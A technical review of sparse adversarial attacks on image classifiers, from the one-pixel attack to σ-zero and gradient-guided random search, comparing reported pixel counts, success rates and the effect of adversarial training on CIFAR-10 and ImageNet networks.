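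The average probability of the wrong label on ImageNet was only 22.9%. Su and colleagues explain that their search only lowered the probability of the correct label and didn't try to raise that of any particular wrong label. They also describe the resulting probabilities as almost uniform across the 1,000 classes, which is an exaggeration, since a uniform distribution would give each class 0.1%. More likely, many of these pictures had a modest probability for the correct label before the attack, so changing one pixel was enough to change the predicted label.

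On the original CIFAR-10 pictures, the wrong labels had average probabilities of 54% to 60%. These may have stayed this low because the search ended as soon as the wrong label was ahead, instead of continuing to raise its probability.

*Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 survey, criticizes the attack for performing poorly compared with gradient-based methods. Its success rate is indeed lower. In the comparison by Su and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method succeeded on 91% to 94% of pictures, but it changed all 1,024 pixels. Comparing attacks that change such different numbers of pixels can't show which search is better at finding a single pixel.

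### Later replications

The public code repository *one pixel attack keras* contains an independent test of the attack on seven CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 pictures per network. The table lists the networks in order of accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy | One pixel | Three pixels | Five pixels | One pixel, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 74.9% | 63% | 92% | 93% | 34.4% |
| CapsNet | 79.8% | 19% | 39% | 36% | 0% |
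| Plain convolutional network | 88.8% | 13% | 58% | 63% | 6.7% |
| Network in Network | 90.8% | 34% | 73% | 73% | 10.0% |
| ResNet | 92.3% | 34% | 79% | 79% | 14.4% |
| DenseNet | 94.7% | 31% | 71% | 69% | 4.4% |
| Wide ResNet | 95.3% | 19% | 58% | 65% | 1.1% |

The 34% for Network in Network is almost the same as the 35.2% that Su and colleagues found on the original test set, and less than half their Kaggle figure. This is good evidence that their lower figure is more typical.

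The table gives the "weak networks" objection some support. LeNet, a small design from the 1990s, was the least accurate network and by far the easiest to fool. But among the other networks, accuracy was a poor predictor of robustness. The plain convolutional network was less accurate than ResNet but much harder to fool with one pixel, and even Wide ResNet, at 95.3% accuracy, was fooled on 19% of the pictures. Su told BBC News in 2017 that he knew of no network much more robust than the others. The range of success rates, from 13% to 63%, suggests that some are, even allowing for an uncertainty of up to about ten percentage points in each figure.

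Changing three pixels instead of one at least doubled the success rate on every network except LeNet. Changing five instead of three made little difference, and the rate fell slightly on DenseNet and CapsNet. A perfect search would not produce such a drop on the same pictures, because an attacker allowed five pixels can leave two unchanged. But a search over 25 numbers is harder than one over 15, and differential evolution may have run out of generations. The five-pixel figures are therefore probably further below the true rates than the one-pixel figures.

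Vargas and Su, two of the three original researchers, later adopted the stricter way of counting. In their follow-up, they kept the same search settings but ignored pictures the network had misclassified before the attack.

Others have changed the search. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) describes an attack on a medical classifier that uses the same five numbers per candidate but a population of 200, with starting values spread evenly over all positions and colours. Torchattacks, a library of ready-made attacks, defaults to a population of 10 and a limit of 10 steps, which gives roughly 100 queries. That is about as many as the random search used, compared with 40,000 in the original attack. Someone who tests a network with those defaults could easily conclude, wrongly, that it resists one-pixel attacks.

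### The 2026 review of 32 studies

In 2026, Morshed and colleagues reviewed the research that grew out of the attack. They searched three databases for work published between October 2017 and February 2026 and included 32 studies. They could not obtain 25 of the 73 papers that passed their initial screening, so the review may be missing much relevant work.

Differential evolution was the most common search method, but Morshed and colleagues warn against concluding that it is the best. The studies used different pictures, networks, goals and settings, so their success rates can't be compared directly. For example, the review lists 58.7% for LeNet on CIFAR-10, close to the 63% in the replication above, and 91% for making a classifier miss dividing cells in pictures of breast tissue. The reverse error, making normal tissue look like dividing cells, was harder to cause, so the 91% doesn't mean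 that medical classifiers are easier to fool in general.

Several newer methods aim to make the search more efficient. OPPSLA generates small programs that select which pixels to try, and it needed about a third as many queries as differential evolution. RISOPA ran up to 57 times faster, but it requires partial access to the network, so it can't always replace differential evolution. Morshed and colleagues describe a physical version of the attack on traffic signs, which succeeded 25% of the time at viewing angles of up to 45 degrees.

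Defences have worked in some narrow tests. One method, which finds suspicious patches of a CIFAR-10 picture and removes the noise from them, stopped 98.6% of one-pixel attacks. The reviewers caution that it can also alter legitimate details, and that defences built for such small pictures may not work on larger ones.

Most of the 32 studies used a narrow range of pictures, often from MNIST or CIFAR-10, and the reviewers considered the pictures highly diverse in only four. They rated 28 studies as reproducible, but only two came with complete code. The reviewers repeat the original attack's success rate of up to 68% on CIFAR-10 without mentioning that the pictures came from the Kaggle set. They attribute the lower rate on ImageNet to larger and richer pictures, but the much sparser search may also have contributed.

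The largest gap in the evidence is that nearly all of it comes from convolutional networks such as LeNet, VGG and ResNet. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and compute how the patches relate to one another. Morshed and colleagues found virtually no standardised measurements of one-pixel attacks on these networks, a variant called Swin, masked autoencoders (which learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures), or the image-processing part of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. They stress that this lack of data doesn't show whether newer networks are more or less vulnerable. Their search covered only papers that use the phrase "one-pixel attack" or "single-pixel attack", so it could have missed tests of transformers with other few-pixel attacks.

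## Attacks that minimise the number of changed pixels

A one-pixel attack fails on most correctly classified pictures. On the original CIFAR-10 test set, Su and colleagues failed to fool the three networks they tested on 65% to 77% of these pictures. Changing more pixels will usually fool the network on the remaining pictures too, but the minimum number varies from picture to picture.

An obvious way to look for that minimum is to run the one-pixel attack with two pixels, then three, and so on until it works. Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2018) did this in *SparseFool*, with 100 pictures per network. On CIFAR-10, the median was 0.15% of the pixels (about 1.5 pixels) for a VGG-19 network and 0.2% (about 2 pixels) for a ResNet-18. On MNIST, the median was 9.43%, or 74 pixels, but another attack on the same network needed only 13. Differential evolution has to choose a row, a column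 and a brightness for each grey pixel, so an attack on 74 pixels searches over 222 numbers at once, which it evidently did badly. It was also slow, taking 103 to 310 seconds per picture.

### Why the count is hard to minimise

The number of changed pixels varies only in whole steps, so gradient methods have no useful gradient to follow. If an attacker reduces the change to a pixel from 0.40 to 0.39, the count stays the same. It drops only when the pixel returns to exactly its original value.

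Cinà and colleagues describe finding the smallest number of pixels that must be changed as an NP-hard problem. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in a time that stays manageable as the input grows. Sorting the pixels is enough to find the minimum for a linear classifier, but attackers have to approximate it for a deep network.

### SparseFool: a flat boundary and an ℓ1 problem

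An attacker can minimise the ℓ1 size of the perturbation as an approximation, in the hope that few pixels change. This makes sense if the boundary between two classes is flat. Each unit of change then moves the image furthest towards the boundary when it is applied to the colour value with the largest weight, so the attacker changes a second value only after the first reaches the end of its range. Minimising the ℓ2 size instead spreads the change over many pixels, because squaring makes one large change count for more than many small ones with the same total.

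DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat, so Modas and colleagues first tried a version of it that minimises ℓ1. It fooled VGG-16 on almost every ImageNet image by changing an average of 0.037% of the pixels, or about 19. But many of the new pixel values fell outside the valid range, and clipping them reduced the success rate to 13%. Clipping during the search instead of afterwards didn't help.

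SparseFool avoids this by changing one value at a time:

1. Run ordinary DeepFool from the current picture x to find a nearby point on the boundary, x_B.
2. Compute w, the gradient of the new class's score minus the gradient of the original class's score at x_B. Treat the boundary as a plane through x_B at right angles to w.
3. Take the unused colour value d with the largest weight in w. Change it in the direction of that weight's sign by the amount that would reach the plane on its own, *|w · (x − x_B)| / |w_d|*.
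4. Cut the new value off at the valid range. If the picture has not reached the plane, return to step 3 and use the next value.
5. Once the picture reaches the plane, check the label. If it has not changed, start again from the new picture.

Suppose the weighted sum must rise by 1.2 to reach the plane, and the largest weight is 2. Raising the value with that weight by 0.6 would be enough, but it can rise by only 0.4, which covers 0.8 of the 1.2. The attack then raises the next value, which has a weight of 1, by 0.4 to cover the rest.

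Step 5 is necessary because the boundary is flat only near x_B, and large changes to a few values can move the picture far from that point. To make success more likely, Modas and colleagues aim for a plane somewhat beyond the boundary, with a setting called λ controlling how far. Raising λ reduces the number of rounds but increases the number of changed pixels.

A 2018 paper reports the median number of pixels its attack changed to fool each classifier. On MNIST, the median was 13 for a LeNet network, and on CIFAR-10 it was 11 for VGG-19 and 13 for ResNet-18. On ImageNet, it was 0.18% of the pixels for VGG-16 (about 90 pixels), 0.23% for ResNet-101 (about 115) and 0.29% for DenseNet-161 (about 146). Setting a similar number of randomly chosen colour values to 0 or 255 changed the label on only 10% to 18% of the ImageNet pictures, so most of the attack's success came from choosing the right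 values to change.

The repeated one-pixel attack had needed only one or two pixels on the same CIFAR-10 networks, so SparseFool was far from the minimum there. But SparseFool was faster, taking 0.34 seconds per picture on VGG-19 instead of 103. It changes more pixels partly because step 3, like JSMA, ignores how far each value can still move.

### CornerSearch: testing large changes directly

SparseFool relies on gradients to predict what a large change will do. Croce and Hein measured the effect instead. Their attack, CornerSearch, needs only the network's scores, and gets its name from the eight extreme colours, which are the corners of a cube whose axes are red, green and blue:

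1. Set each pixel in turn to each of the eight colours, and record all the class scores. If any of these changes fools the network, stop.
2. For each wrong class, rank the one-pixel changes by how far they bring that class's score towards or past the correct one. Make one more ranking for errors of any kind.
3. Starting with k = 2, draw k changes at random from the top N of a ranking and apply them together. Repeat this 1,000 times for each ranking.
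4. If no combination works, raise k by one and return to step 3.

The draws favour the top of the list. The chance of picking the change in position i is

*P(i) = (2N − 2i + 1) / N².*

With N = 100, as in the main experiment, the first change has a probability of 1.99% and the last 0.01%. CornerSearch draws changes at random instead of always taking the top k because two changes that work well separately may add little to each other. Repeated draws let the attack try many combinations, some of which may work well together. It can still miss pixels that have no effect alone, like the two black pixels in the earlier example, because neither would rank in the top 100.

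The attack takes many queries. A CIFAR-10 picture has ten rankings, so each value of k takes up to 10,000 queries, and a search that reaches the limit of 50 pixels takes almost 500,000. But queries within the same round don't depend on each other's results, so the attacker can run them in large batches.

Croce and Hein compared CornerSearch with older attacks on the Network in Network classifier, using the first 1,000 test images in each dataset. The figures in the table are pixel counts from 2019. The pointwise attack starts from a perturbation that already fools the classifier and restores pixels step by step, also without using gradients.

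| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST median | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 99.6% | 46 | 100% | 47 |
| Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack | 87.9% | 44 | 100% | 11 |
| SparseFool | 100% | 12 | 100% | 12 |
| Pointwise attack | 92.4% | 8 | 100% | 3 |
| CornerSearch | 97.4% | 7 | 99.6% | 2 |

The two attacks that don't use gradients did best, although they had less information about the network. Part of the gap may come from the software. Carlini and Wagner's attack changed an average of 46 pixels on MNIST in this test, but Carlini and Wagner had reported an average of 8.5 for the easiest wrong label and 33 for the hardest. Croce and Hein used a different network and a version of the attack from a public library.

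On larger pictures, they tested a ResNet-50 on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad classes. Across 89 pictures, CornerSearch changed a median of 50 pixels (0.1% of the picture) and SparseFool changed 101. CornerSearch failed on about six of the pictures and took 55 times as long as SparseFool. With only nine classes, a picture has fewer similar wrong labels, so these medians may be higher than they would be on the full ImageNet.

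### Walking along the boundary

Most gradient attacks start at the original picture, where the gradient may be of little use, as it was after defensive distillation. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) instead start with a real picture that the network assigns to a different class, and mix it with the original until the result lies on the boundary between the two classes. They then move along the boundary towards the original. Near the boundary, the two classes have almost equal scores, and the gradient is more likely to be informative.

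In each round, the attack looks for the step that leaves the fewest values different from the original. The new picture must lie on the boundary as estimated from the gradient, the step must be short enough for that estimate to be reliable, and all values must stay valid. Some values can therefore return to exactly their original level while others move further to compensate.

Brendel and colleagues report the median share of the input that their attack changed. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it was 0.00228, which corresponds to 7 of the 3,072 colour values but not to a whole number of pixels. On MNIST, the median was 6 pixels for a network with defensive distillation and 56 for an adversarially trained one. JSMA's medians on the same three networks were 107, 65 and 179, respectively.

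The figure of 56 pixels was much too high. Croce and Hein also tested an adversarially trained MNIST network from the same research group, and CornerSearch fooled it on all 500 test pictures by changing at most 15 pixels. With the same limit, SparseFool failed on 96% of the pictures, so gradients seem to be a poor guide on this network, even for an attack that stays near the decision boundary.

Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, wanted an attack that needs no wrongly labelled starting picture and no small optimisation problem in every round. Theirs, called FMN, keeps a budget k for the number of changed values and adjusts it as it goes:

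1. If the network still labels the picture correctly, raise k. Before the first success, estimate the increase from the margin and its gradient. After that, raise k by a small percentage.
2. If the label is wrong, save the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, and lower k by a small percentage.
3. Move all the values one step in the direction that lowers the margin fastest.
4. Keep the k largest changes, reset the rest to zero, and cut off any values outside the valid range.

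The picture moves back and forth across the boundary by smaller and smaller amounts as the percentages and step sizes shrink. A weakness is that step 4 keeps the largest changes. Carlini and Wagner had found that these are not always the most useful.

### σ-zero: a smooth version of the count

Cinà and colleagues, whose attack appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, replace the count with a function that has a useful slope. They start by writing the count as the sum of sign(δᵢ)² over all the colour values, where δᵢ is the change to value i. The sign is −1, 0 or 1, so its square is 1 for every changed value and 0 for the rest. They then replace sign(δᵢ) with δᵢ / √(δᵢ² + σ), which gives

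*smooth count = Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.*

A change of 0.01 adds 0.09 to this sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, and a change of 0.5 adds 0.996. As σ approaches zero, the sum approaches the true count. With d as the number of colour values, the attack minimises

*loss(x + δ) + smooth count / d, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.*

While the label is correct, the loss is the margin plus 1. Once the label is wrong, the loss is 0 and has no slope, so only the smooth count affects the next step. The attack switches between causing an error and reducing the number of changes, and the attacker doesn't have to tune a constant like the c in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

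It starts with no perturbation, a step size η of 1 and a threshold τ of 0.3. Each of its 1,000 rounds then works as follows:

1. Compute g, the gradient of the whole expression with respect to δ.
2. Divide g by its largest absolute component, so that the largest becomes 1 or −1.
3. Update the perturbation to *δ − η · g*, and cut off any values of x + δ outside the valid range.
4. Set every δᵢ with an absolute value below τ to zero.
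5. Reduce η, following a cosine curve.
6. If the label is now wrong, raise τ by 0.01 · η. If it is still correct, lower τ by the same amount.
7. If the label is wrong and fewer values differ than in the best perturbation so far, save this one.

After the last round, the attack returns the saved perturbation, or reports a failure if there is none.

In the first round, every δᵢ is zero, so the smooth count has zero gradient and the margin alone determines the step. The value with the steepest gradient moves by up to the full range, and step 4 undoes the change to every value whose gradient is less than 30% as steep.

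Once the label is wrong, the smooth count has the strongest effect on the smallest remaining changes. For changes much larger than √σ, or about 0.03, its slope is close to 2σ/|δᵢ|³, so it is eight times as steep for a change of 0.3 as for one of 0.6. Step 2 also cancels the factor σ, which helps explain why the choice of σ hardly matters. On one CIFAR-10 network, the median stayed between 12 and 14 as σ varied from 0.1 down to 0.0000001.

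The smooth count needs the threshold because it leaves many values very close to zero but not exactly zero. When Cinà and colleagues removed the threshold, the median number of changed values on two CIFAR-10 networks rose from 32 and 20 to more than 3,000, almost the whole picture. Leaving out step 2 roughly doubled both medians. Fixing the threshold at its starting value gave medians of 32 and 21, nearly the same as with the full attack, although they call all the main components essential. Every variant kept the smooth count, so the test doesn't measure how much that formula contributes.

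### What σ-zero found

The main comparison gave each attack 1,000 rounds and counted any wrong label as a success. The results are median numbers of changed colour values, not pixels. EAD minimises a mixture of ℓ1 and ℓ2, and the boundary attack, by Brendel and colleagues, was started from a picture that the network already mislabels.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks | CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ1 attacks | ImageNet, ResNet-18 |
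|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 3,072 | 3,072 | 3,072 | not tested |
| EAD | 126 | 90 | 800 | 460 |
| FMN | 7 | 26 | 52 | 12 |
| Boundary attack | 7 | 16 | 34 | 7 |
| σ-zero | 5 | 11 | 32 | 5 |

σ-zero had the lowest median on all four networks. The boundary attack came closest but took 232 seconds per picture on ResNet-18, against 1.2 for σ-zero. FMN was about as fast as σ-zero, and with only 100 rounds it had a slightly lower median on the undefended CIFAR-10 network (8 against 9), although it failed on about 1% of the pictures and σ-zero never failed.

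The undefended network is a WideResNet-28-10, a much more accurate design than those in the 2019 tests. σ-zero's median of five colour values on this network corresponds to between two and five pixels. CornerSearch's median of two pixels on Network in Network could involve up to six colour values, so σ-zero's figure is not clearly lower. Cinà and colleagues did not include CornerSearch in their comparison.

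The ImageNet medians understate how many values must be changed, because pictures that the network already mislabels count as zero. ResNet-18's reported accuracy is 76.5%, so about a quarter of the pictures start at zero. Changing five values was therefore enough for only about a third of the pictures that it had classified correctly. One network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks had a lower median than the undefended ResNet-18, at 3, because its accuracy was only 62.6% and more of its pictures started at zero. When σ-zero could change up to 24 values, this network still classified 23% of all the pictures correctly, compared with 17% for ResNet-18. On two other robust networks, every attack had a median of zero.

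### The same norm, a different count

SparseFool and EAD both minimise ℓ1 in some form, but the number of changed pixels also depends on the algorithm. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, February 2026) compares two attacks that use almost the same measure of perturbation size. ℓ1-APGD takes a gradient step and then moves the perturbation back inside an ℓ1 limit. The other attack uses the Frank–Wolfe method, which in each round works out which perturbation within the limit would be best if the network were linear, then moves part of the way towards it. This method needs p slightly above 1, so the researchers used 1.01.

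The paper tests both attacks on nine networks, four of them vision transformers, using four image datasets. An index of 1 should favour few changes at least as strongly as an index of 1.01, yet ℓ1-APGD changed a larger share of the pixels than the other attack on most networks. One sentence in the paper describes ℓ1-APGD's perturbations as sparser, but the pixel counts and the rest of the discussion contradict it.

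One possible reason is that each Frank–Wolfe step concentrates on a handful of values. For p above 1, the best change to each value is proportional to the size of its gradient raised to the power 1/(p − 1), unless the valid range limits it. At p = 1.01, that is the 100th power, so a value with a gradient 90% as steep as the steepest one gets less than 0.003% as much change, and one with half the gradient gets practically none.

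These are not minimum counts, because Duhme and colleagues chose the size limit so that each attack cut a network's accuracy to a third of its normal level, and they counted even the faintest changes. Still, the result gives reason not to treat an ℓ1 attack's pixel count as a property of the network. After adversarial training, attacks with p close to 1 had to change almost the whole picture, but a method that directly limits the number of changed pixels might have needed far fewer.

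### Measuring the distance from the best known result

New attacks usually beat the old ones in the papers that introduce them. *AttackBench* (2024) attributes this partly to tests that run the attacks with different settings and different numbers of calls to the network. The benchmark compares more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks, in over 800 configurations, on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Only a few did better than all their competitors, and programming problems kept many from finding smaller perturbations or from running at all.

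SparseFool may be an example of such a problem. Its median in the table above is 3,072, which means its typical perturbation changed every value in the picture. On other undefended CIFAR-10 networks, Modas and colleagues had found medians of 11 and 13 pixels, and Croce and Hein found 12 using their own version of the attack. Cinà and colleagues used existing code with its default settings, and either the code or the settings could have caused the higher median.

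The benchmark ranks attacks by how close they come to an "empirical oracle", which combines the attacks' best results, much like the attack frontier of Scionis and colleagues. Cinà and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the benchmark, report that σ-zero came very close to the oracle on nine further robust networks and clearly beat the other ℓ0 attacks. The oracle includes σ-zero's own results, so if σ-zero is usually the best attack, it will be close to the oracle almost by definition.

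σ-zero appears to miss some small perturbations. In tests with a budget of 20 pixels on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found that σ-zero left 19% to 37% of the pictures correctly classified, while a newer attack left 3% to 12%. Part of the gap may arise because σ-zero is designed to change few colour values rather than few pixels, so it does not favour changing a second value in an already changed pixel over changing one in a new pixel.

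## How many pixels it takes now: attacks with a fixed budget

The newer attack in that comparison is Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), from November 2026. Its task is simpler than σ-zero's because its budget is fixed at k pixels. It only has to cause an error, and it can change all k pixels at full strength from the start.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which introduced GRS, describes every attack of this kind as a local search. The attack holds a set of k pixels and a new colour for each. It proposes a change, such as swapping two of the pixels for two others, and then decides whether to keep it. An attack can use the gradient for the proposal, the decision, both or neither.

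### Random swaps: Sparse-RS

The simplest of these attacks doesn't use the gradient at all. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, designed it for attackers who see only the network's scores, and allowed it 10,000 queries per picture:

1. Choose k pixels at random and set each to a random extreme colour.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours, and set the same number of other pixels to random extreme colours.
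3. Query the network. If the margin has fallen, keep the swap. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Go back to step 2 until the network errs or the queries run out.

The attack swaps fewer pixels at a time as it proceeds. With 20 pixels and a starting share of 80%, it begins by swapping 16 and ends by swapping one or two.

Such a blind search is practical only because it rejects bad swaps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* illustrates this with a simplified picture of 1,024 pixels, 50 of which help the attacker. The attacker may change 20 pixels, and 10 of them must be helpful. Drawing 20 new pixels each time would succeed at most about once in 70 million attempts. Swapping one pixel at a time and keeping only the improvements takes about 300 steps, because the search finds its first helpful pixel after about 20 steps and keeps it from then on.

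By changing 50 pixels, or 0.1% of the picture, Sparse-RS raised the error rate of a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 to 95.8%. PGD0 reached 81.2%, although it uses gradients. CornerSearch reached 72% on a smaller sample, with 600,000 queries per picture.

Croce and colleagues also ran the attack with a budget of colour values instead of pixels. On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training, changing 24 pixels raised the error rate to 85.7%, but changing 24 colour values raised it to only 63.4%.

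A fixed-budget attack can also show how many pixels must be changed in the hardest picture. Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, ran Sparse-RS with different budgets to find the smallest one that fooled a network on every CIFAR-10 test picture it had classified correctly. That budget was 10 pixels for a ResNet-18 with 95.6% accuracy and 7 for a VGG-19 with 93.9%. Each budget had to be large enough for the hardest of more than 9,000 pictures, so a typical picture needs fewer pixels.

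Later attacks of this type need few queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tests one called BruSLeAttack on an undefended CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. With a budget of 10 pixels, it succeeded on 99.07% of the pictures, and the successful attacks took 98 queries on average. With 30 pixels, it always succeeded, after an average of 22 queries.

### Following the gradient: sparse PGD

Sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), by Zhong and Liu, relies on the gradient completely. It stores a colour change and a score for every pixel in the picture, but applies the colour changes only to the k pixels with the highest scores. Each round works like this:

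1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the altered picture.
2. Move the colour changes one step in the direction that raises the loss, and cut off any values outside the valid range.
3. Move the scores in the direction that raises the loss, and select the k highest again.
4. Stop if the label is wrong. If the selection has stayed the same for three rounds, replace all the scores with random ones.

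Without the random restart in step 4, the search gets stuck, because small changes in the scores usually leave the same k pixels ranked highest. On one network trained against ℓ1 attacks, adding the restart cut robust accuracy at 20 pixels from 33.9% to 18.1%.

The attack has two versions. The "projected" one updates only the colours of the selected pixels. The "unprojected" one updates the colours of all pixels, so a pixel that enters the selection later already has a useful colour. Neither version is better on every network.

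Both versions keep every step, even one that makes the network more confident in the correct label. This makes the attack faster. sPGD finds strong perturbations in 20 rounds, which is fast enough for use during training, whereas Sparse-RS performs badly with fewer than about 100 queries.

Because Sparse-RS and sPGD fail on different pictures, Zhong and Liu combined them in sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). It runs unprojected sPGD, then projected sPGD, then Sparse-RS, for up to 10,000 rounds each, and tries each attack only on the pictures where the earlier ones failed. A picture counts as robust only if all three attacks fail. sAA was the standard test for pixel budgets until GRS, and it is still stronger than GRS on some networks.

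### The five rules of GRS

Gradients are a poor guide to large changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* bounds the error in the prediction for a single new pixel:

*|actual change in margin − predicted change| ≤ λC/2.*

Here C is the number of colour channels, and λ limits how fast the gradient can change with the pixel's colour. For a colour picture the error can be as large as 1.5λ. If no value moved by more than 8/255, the bound would be about a thousand times smaller, which is why gradients are more dependable for ℓ∞ attacks.

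Since λ is unknown, the researchers measured the gradient's reliability directly. They stopped a search partway through on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet networks, tried out individual changes and compared the true effect of each with the prediction. From the results they drew five rules:

1. **Keep a change only if the margin really falls.** On two networks trained against sparse attacks, the pixels that the gradient ranked highest tended to be worse than the others. When GRS kept every proposal, as sPGD does, it left 12 to 29 percentage points more of the CIFAR-10 pictures correctly classified.
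2. **Follow the gradient loosely when adding pixels.** The attack scores each pixel by its slope times the room its colour has left to move, which is the ranking that gives the exact minimum for a linear classifier. On two ImageNet networks, the top 0.1% of pixels should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. They actually raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.
3. **Follow it more closely when removing pixels.** On four robust ImageNet networks, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was about 0.64 for removals and at most 0.12 for additions.
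4. **Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient favours, and then leave it alone.** On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, this was the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.
5. **Do not propose the same pixel twice until a change succeeds.** After a rejected proposal the gradient is still the same, so the attack would otherwise keep trying the same few pixels.

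Rules 2 and 3 use one formula. If z is a pixel's score in standard deviations above the average, the attack draws pixels with

*probability proportional to e^(z/T).*

T is 4 for additions and 1 for removals. For removals, a high score means that the pixel contributes little. A pixel whose score is four standard deviations above the average is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one when T = 4, and 55 times as likely when T = 1.

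Apart from these rules, GRS works like Sparse-RS. It starts from random pixels and colours and swaps fewer of them as it goes. Each step takes about three times as much computation as a query, because GRS also computes the gradient. In the researchers' timings, GRS was still 3.7 to 5 times as fast as running all three parts of sparse-AutoAttack in full.

Across 18 combinations of network and budget, GRS was significantly stronger than the other method on eight, significantly weaker on one and about equal on nine.

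### Counts on standard networks

The table gives the share of all test pictures that networks without adversarial training still classified correctly under each attack. The CIFAR-10 network is a ResNet-18, and the ImageNet network is a ResNet-50.

| Pictures | Pixels changed | Share of picture | Accuracy before attack | After sparse-AutoAttack | After GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.5% | about 94% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
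| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.0% | about 94% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | 20 | 0.04% | about 76% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet | 50 | 0.1% | about 76% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet | 100 | 0.2% | about 76% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

The accuracies before attack are typical values for these designs. A similar CIFAR-10 network in Zhong and Liu's tests had an accuracy of 93.9%. The accuracy before attack matters most on ImageNet, where the network gets about a quarter of the pictures wrong without any attack. By changing 20 pixels, GRS fooled the network on about 77% of the pictures it would otherwise have classified correctly.

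Twenty pixels are more than enough to fool this network on the typical ImageNet picture. For the typical CIFAR-10 picture, three are enough. In a further test on 1,000 pictures, the network still classified 20.6% correctly when sparse-AutoAttack was allowed to change three pixels in each, so the attack succeeded on roughly 78% of the pictures that the network had originally classified correctly. Fooling the ImageNet network takes more pixels, but they make up a much smaller share of the picture.

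These figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and they are slightly too high. If we count a picture as fooled when either attack succeeds, the CIFAR-10 figure at five pixels falls to 5.0%, and the ImageNet figure at 20 pixels falls to 15.0%. Results differ much more among the other attacks. With five pixels on the same CIFAR-10 network, σ-zero left 26.7% of pictures correctly classified, and GreedyPixel, which tries pixels in a fixed order, left 61.1%.

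### How training moves the count

Sparse-AutoAttack fooled a standard CIFAR-10 network on every picture when allowed to change 20 pixels. Adversarial training raises the number of pixels needed, and how much depends on which attack the network trained against. This table combines 20-pixel results on CIFAR-10 from Zhong and Liu and from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*.

| Trained against | Networks | Accuracy before attack | After sparse-AutoAttack | After GRS |
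|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 93.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| ℓ∞ attacks | 5 | 85–92% (four of the five) | 5–9% | 3–9% |
| ℓ2 attacks | 4 | 90–95% | 5–14% | 6–12% |
| ℓ1 attacks | 2 | 76–81% | 17% | not tested |
| Sparse attacks (sAT) | 1 | 84.5% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| Sparse attacks (sTRADES) | 1 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 58.0% |

Training against faint changes to the whole picture therefore gives only a little protection against large changes to 20 pixels. Training against ℓ1 attacks protects somewhat more, probably because those attacks tend to concentrate their changes on fewer pixels.

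Zhong and Liu trained the last two networks on sparse perturbations. For every batch of training pictures, they ran 20 rounds of sPGD with a budget of 120 pixels, six times the budget of the later test. In sAT, the network learns to give the altered pictures their correct labels. In sTRADES, it learns from the original pictures and also learns to give each altered picture nearly the same output as its original. sTRADES did better before and after the attack.

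The strongest attacks had to change 3 pixels per picture to cut the standard network's accuracy on the test pictures to about 20%. They had to change 10 for one of the ℓ∞-trained networks and 30 for sAT.

Training on sparse perturbations helps only if the attack used for training is strong. Croce and Hein trained a network with PGD0 and measured 46% robust accuracy at ten pixels. When Zhong and Liu repeated this training with the same settings, robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack was 15.1%. Most of the apparent robustness probably came from testing with the weaker attacks available in 2019.

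### Why gradient attacks overstate the two sparse-trained networks

The sAT network still classified about 75% of the pictures correctly under either version of sPGD, but only 35.2% under Sparse-RS. The sTRADES network classified 84.0% and 80.5% correctly under the two versions of sPGD, and 61.4% under Sparse-RS. Anyone who tested these networks with sPGD alone would conclude that changing 20 pixels hardly affects them.

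Both networks were trained against sPGD, so they learned to resist the pixels it selects, and their gradients now lead it to poor choices. sPGD keeps every step, so it doesn't correct these mistakes. Sparse-RS avoids the problem by not using the gradient, and GRS limits it by discarding any change that doesn't reduce the margin.

As the budget on sAT rose from 5 to 30 pixels, accuracy under projected sPGD fell only from 80.4% to 72.0%, while accuracy under Sparse-RS fell from 73.0% to 19.5%. Projected sPGD barely improved with six times the budget, so the high accuracy it left is probably due to a weakness in the attack.

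Another of Zhong and Liu's experiments shows that even the 58% for sTRADES is too high. When they restricted the changes to two squares of 3 by 3 pixels, sparse-AutoAttack left only 46.7% of the pictures correctly classified by the sTRADES network. Two such squares contain at most 18 pixels, so each of these perturbations also fits within a budget of 20 pixels placed anywhere. An attack that can choose any 20 pixels should therefore do at least as well, but neither sparse-AutoAttack nor GRS did. Zhong and Liu instead interpret the result as a weakness against types of change not used in the network's training.

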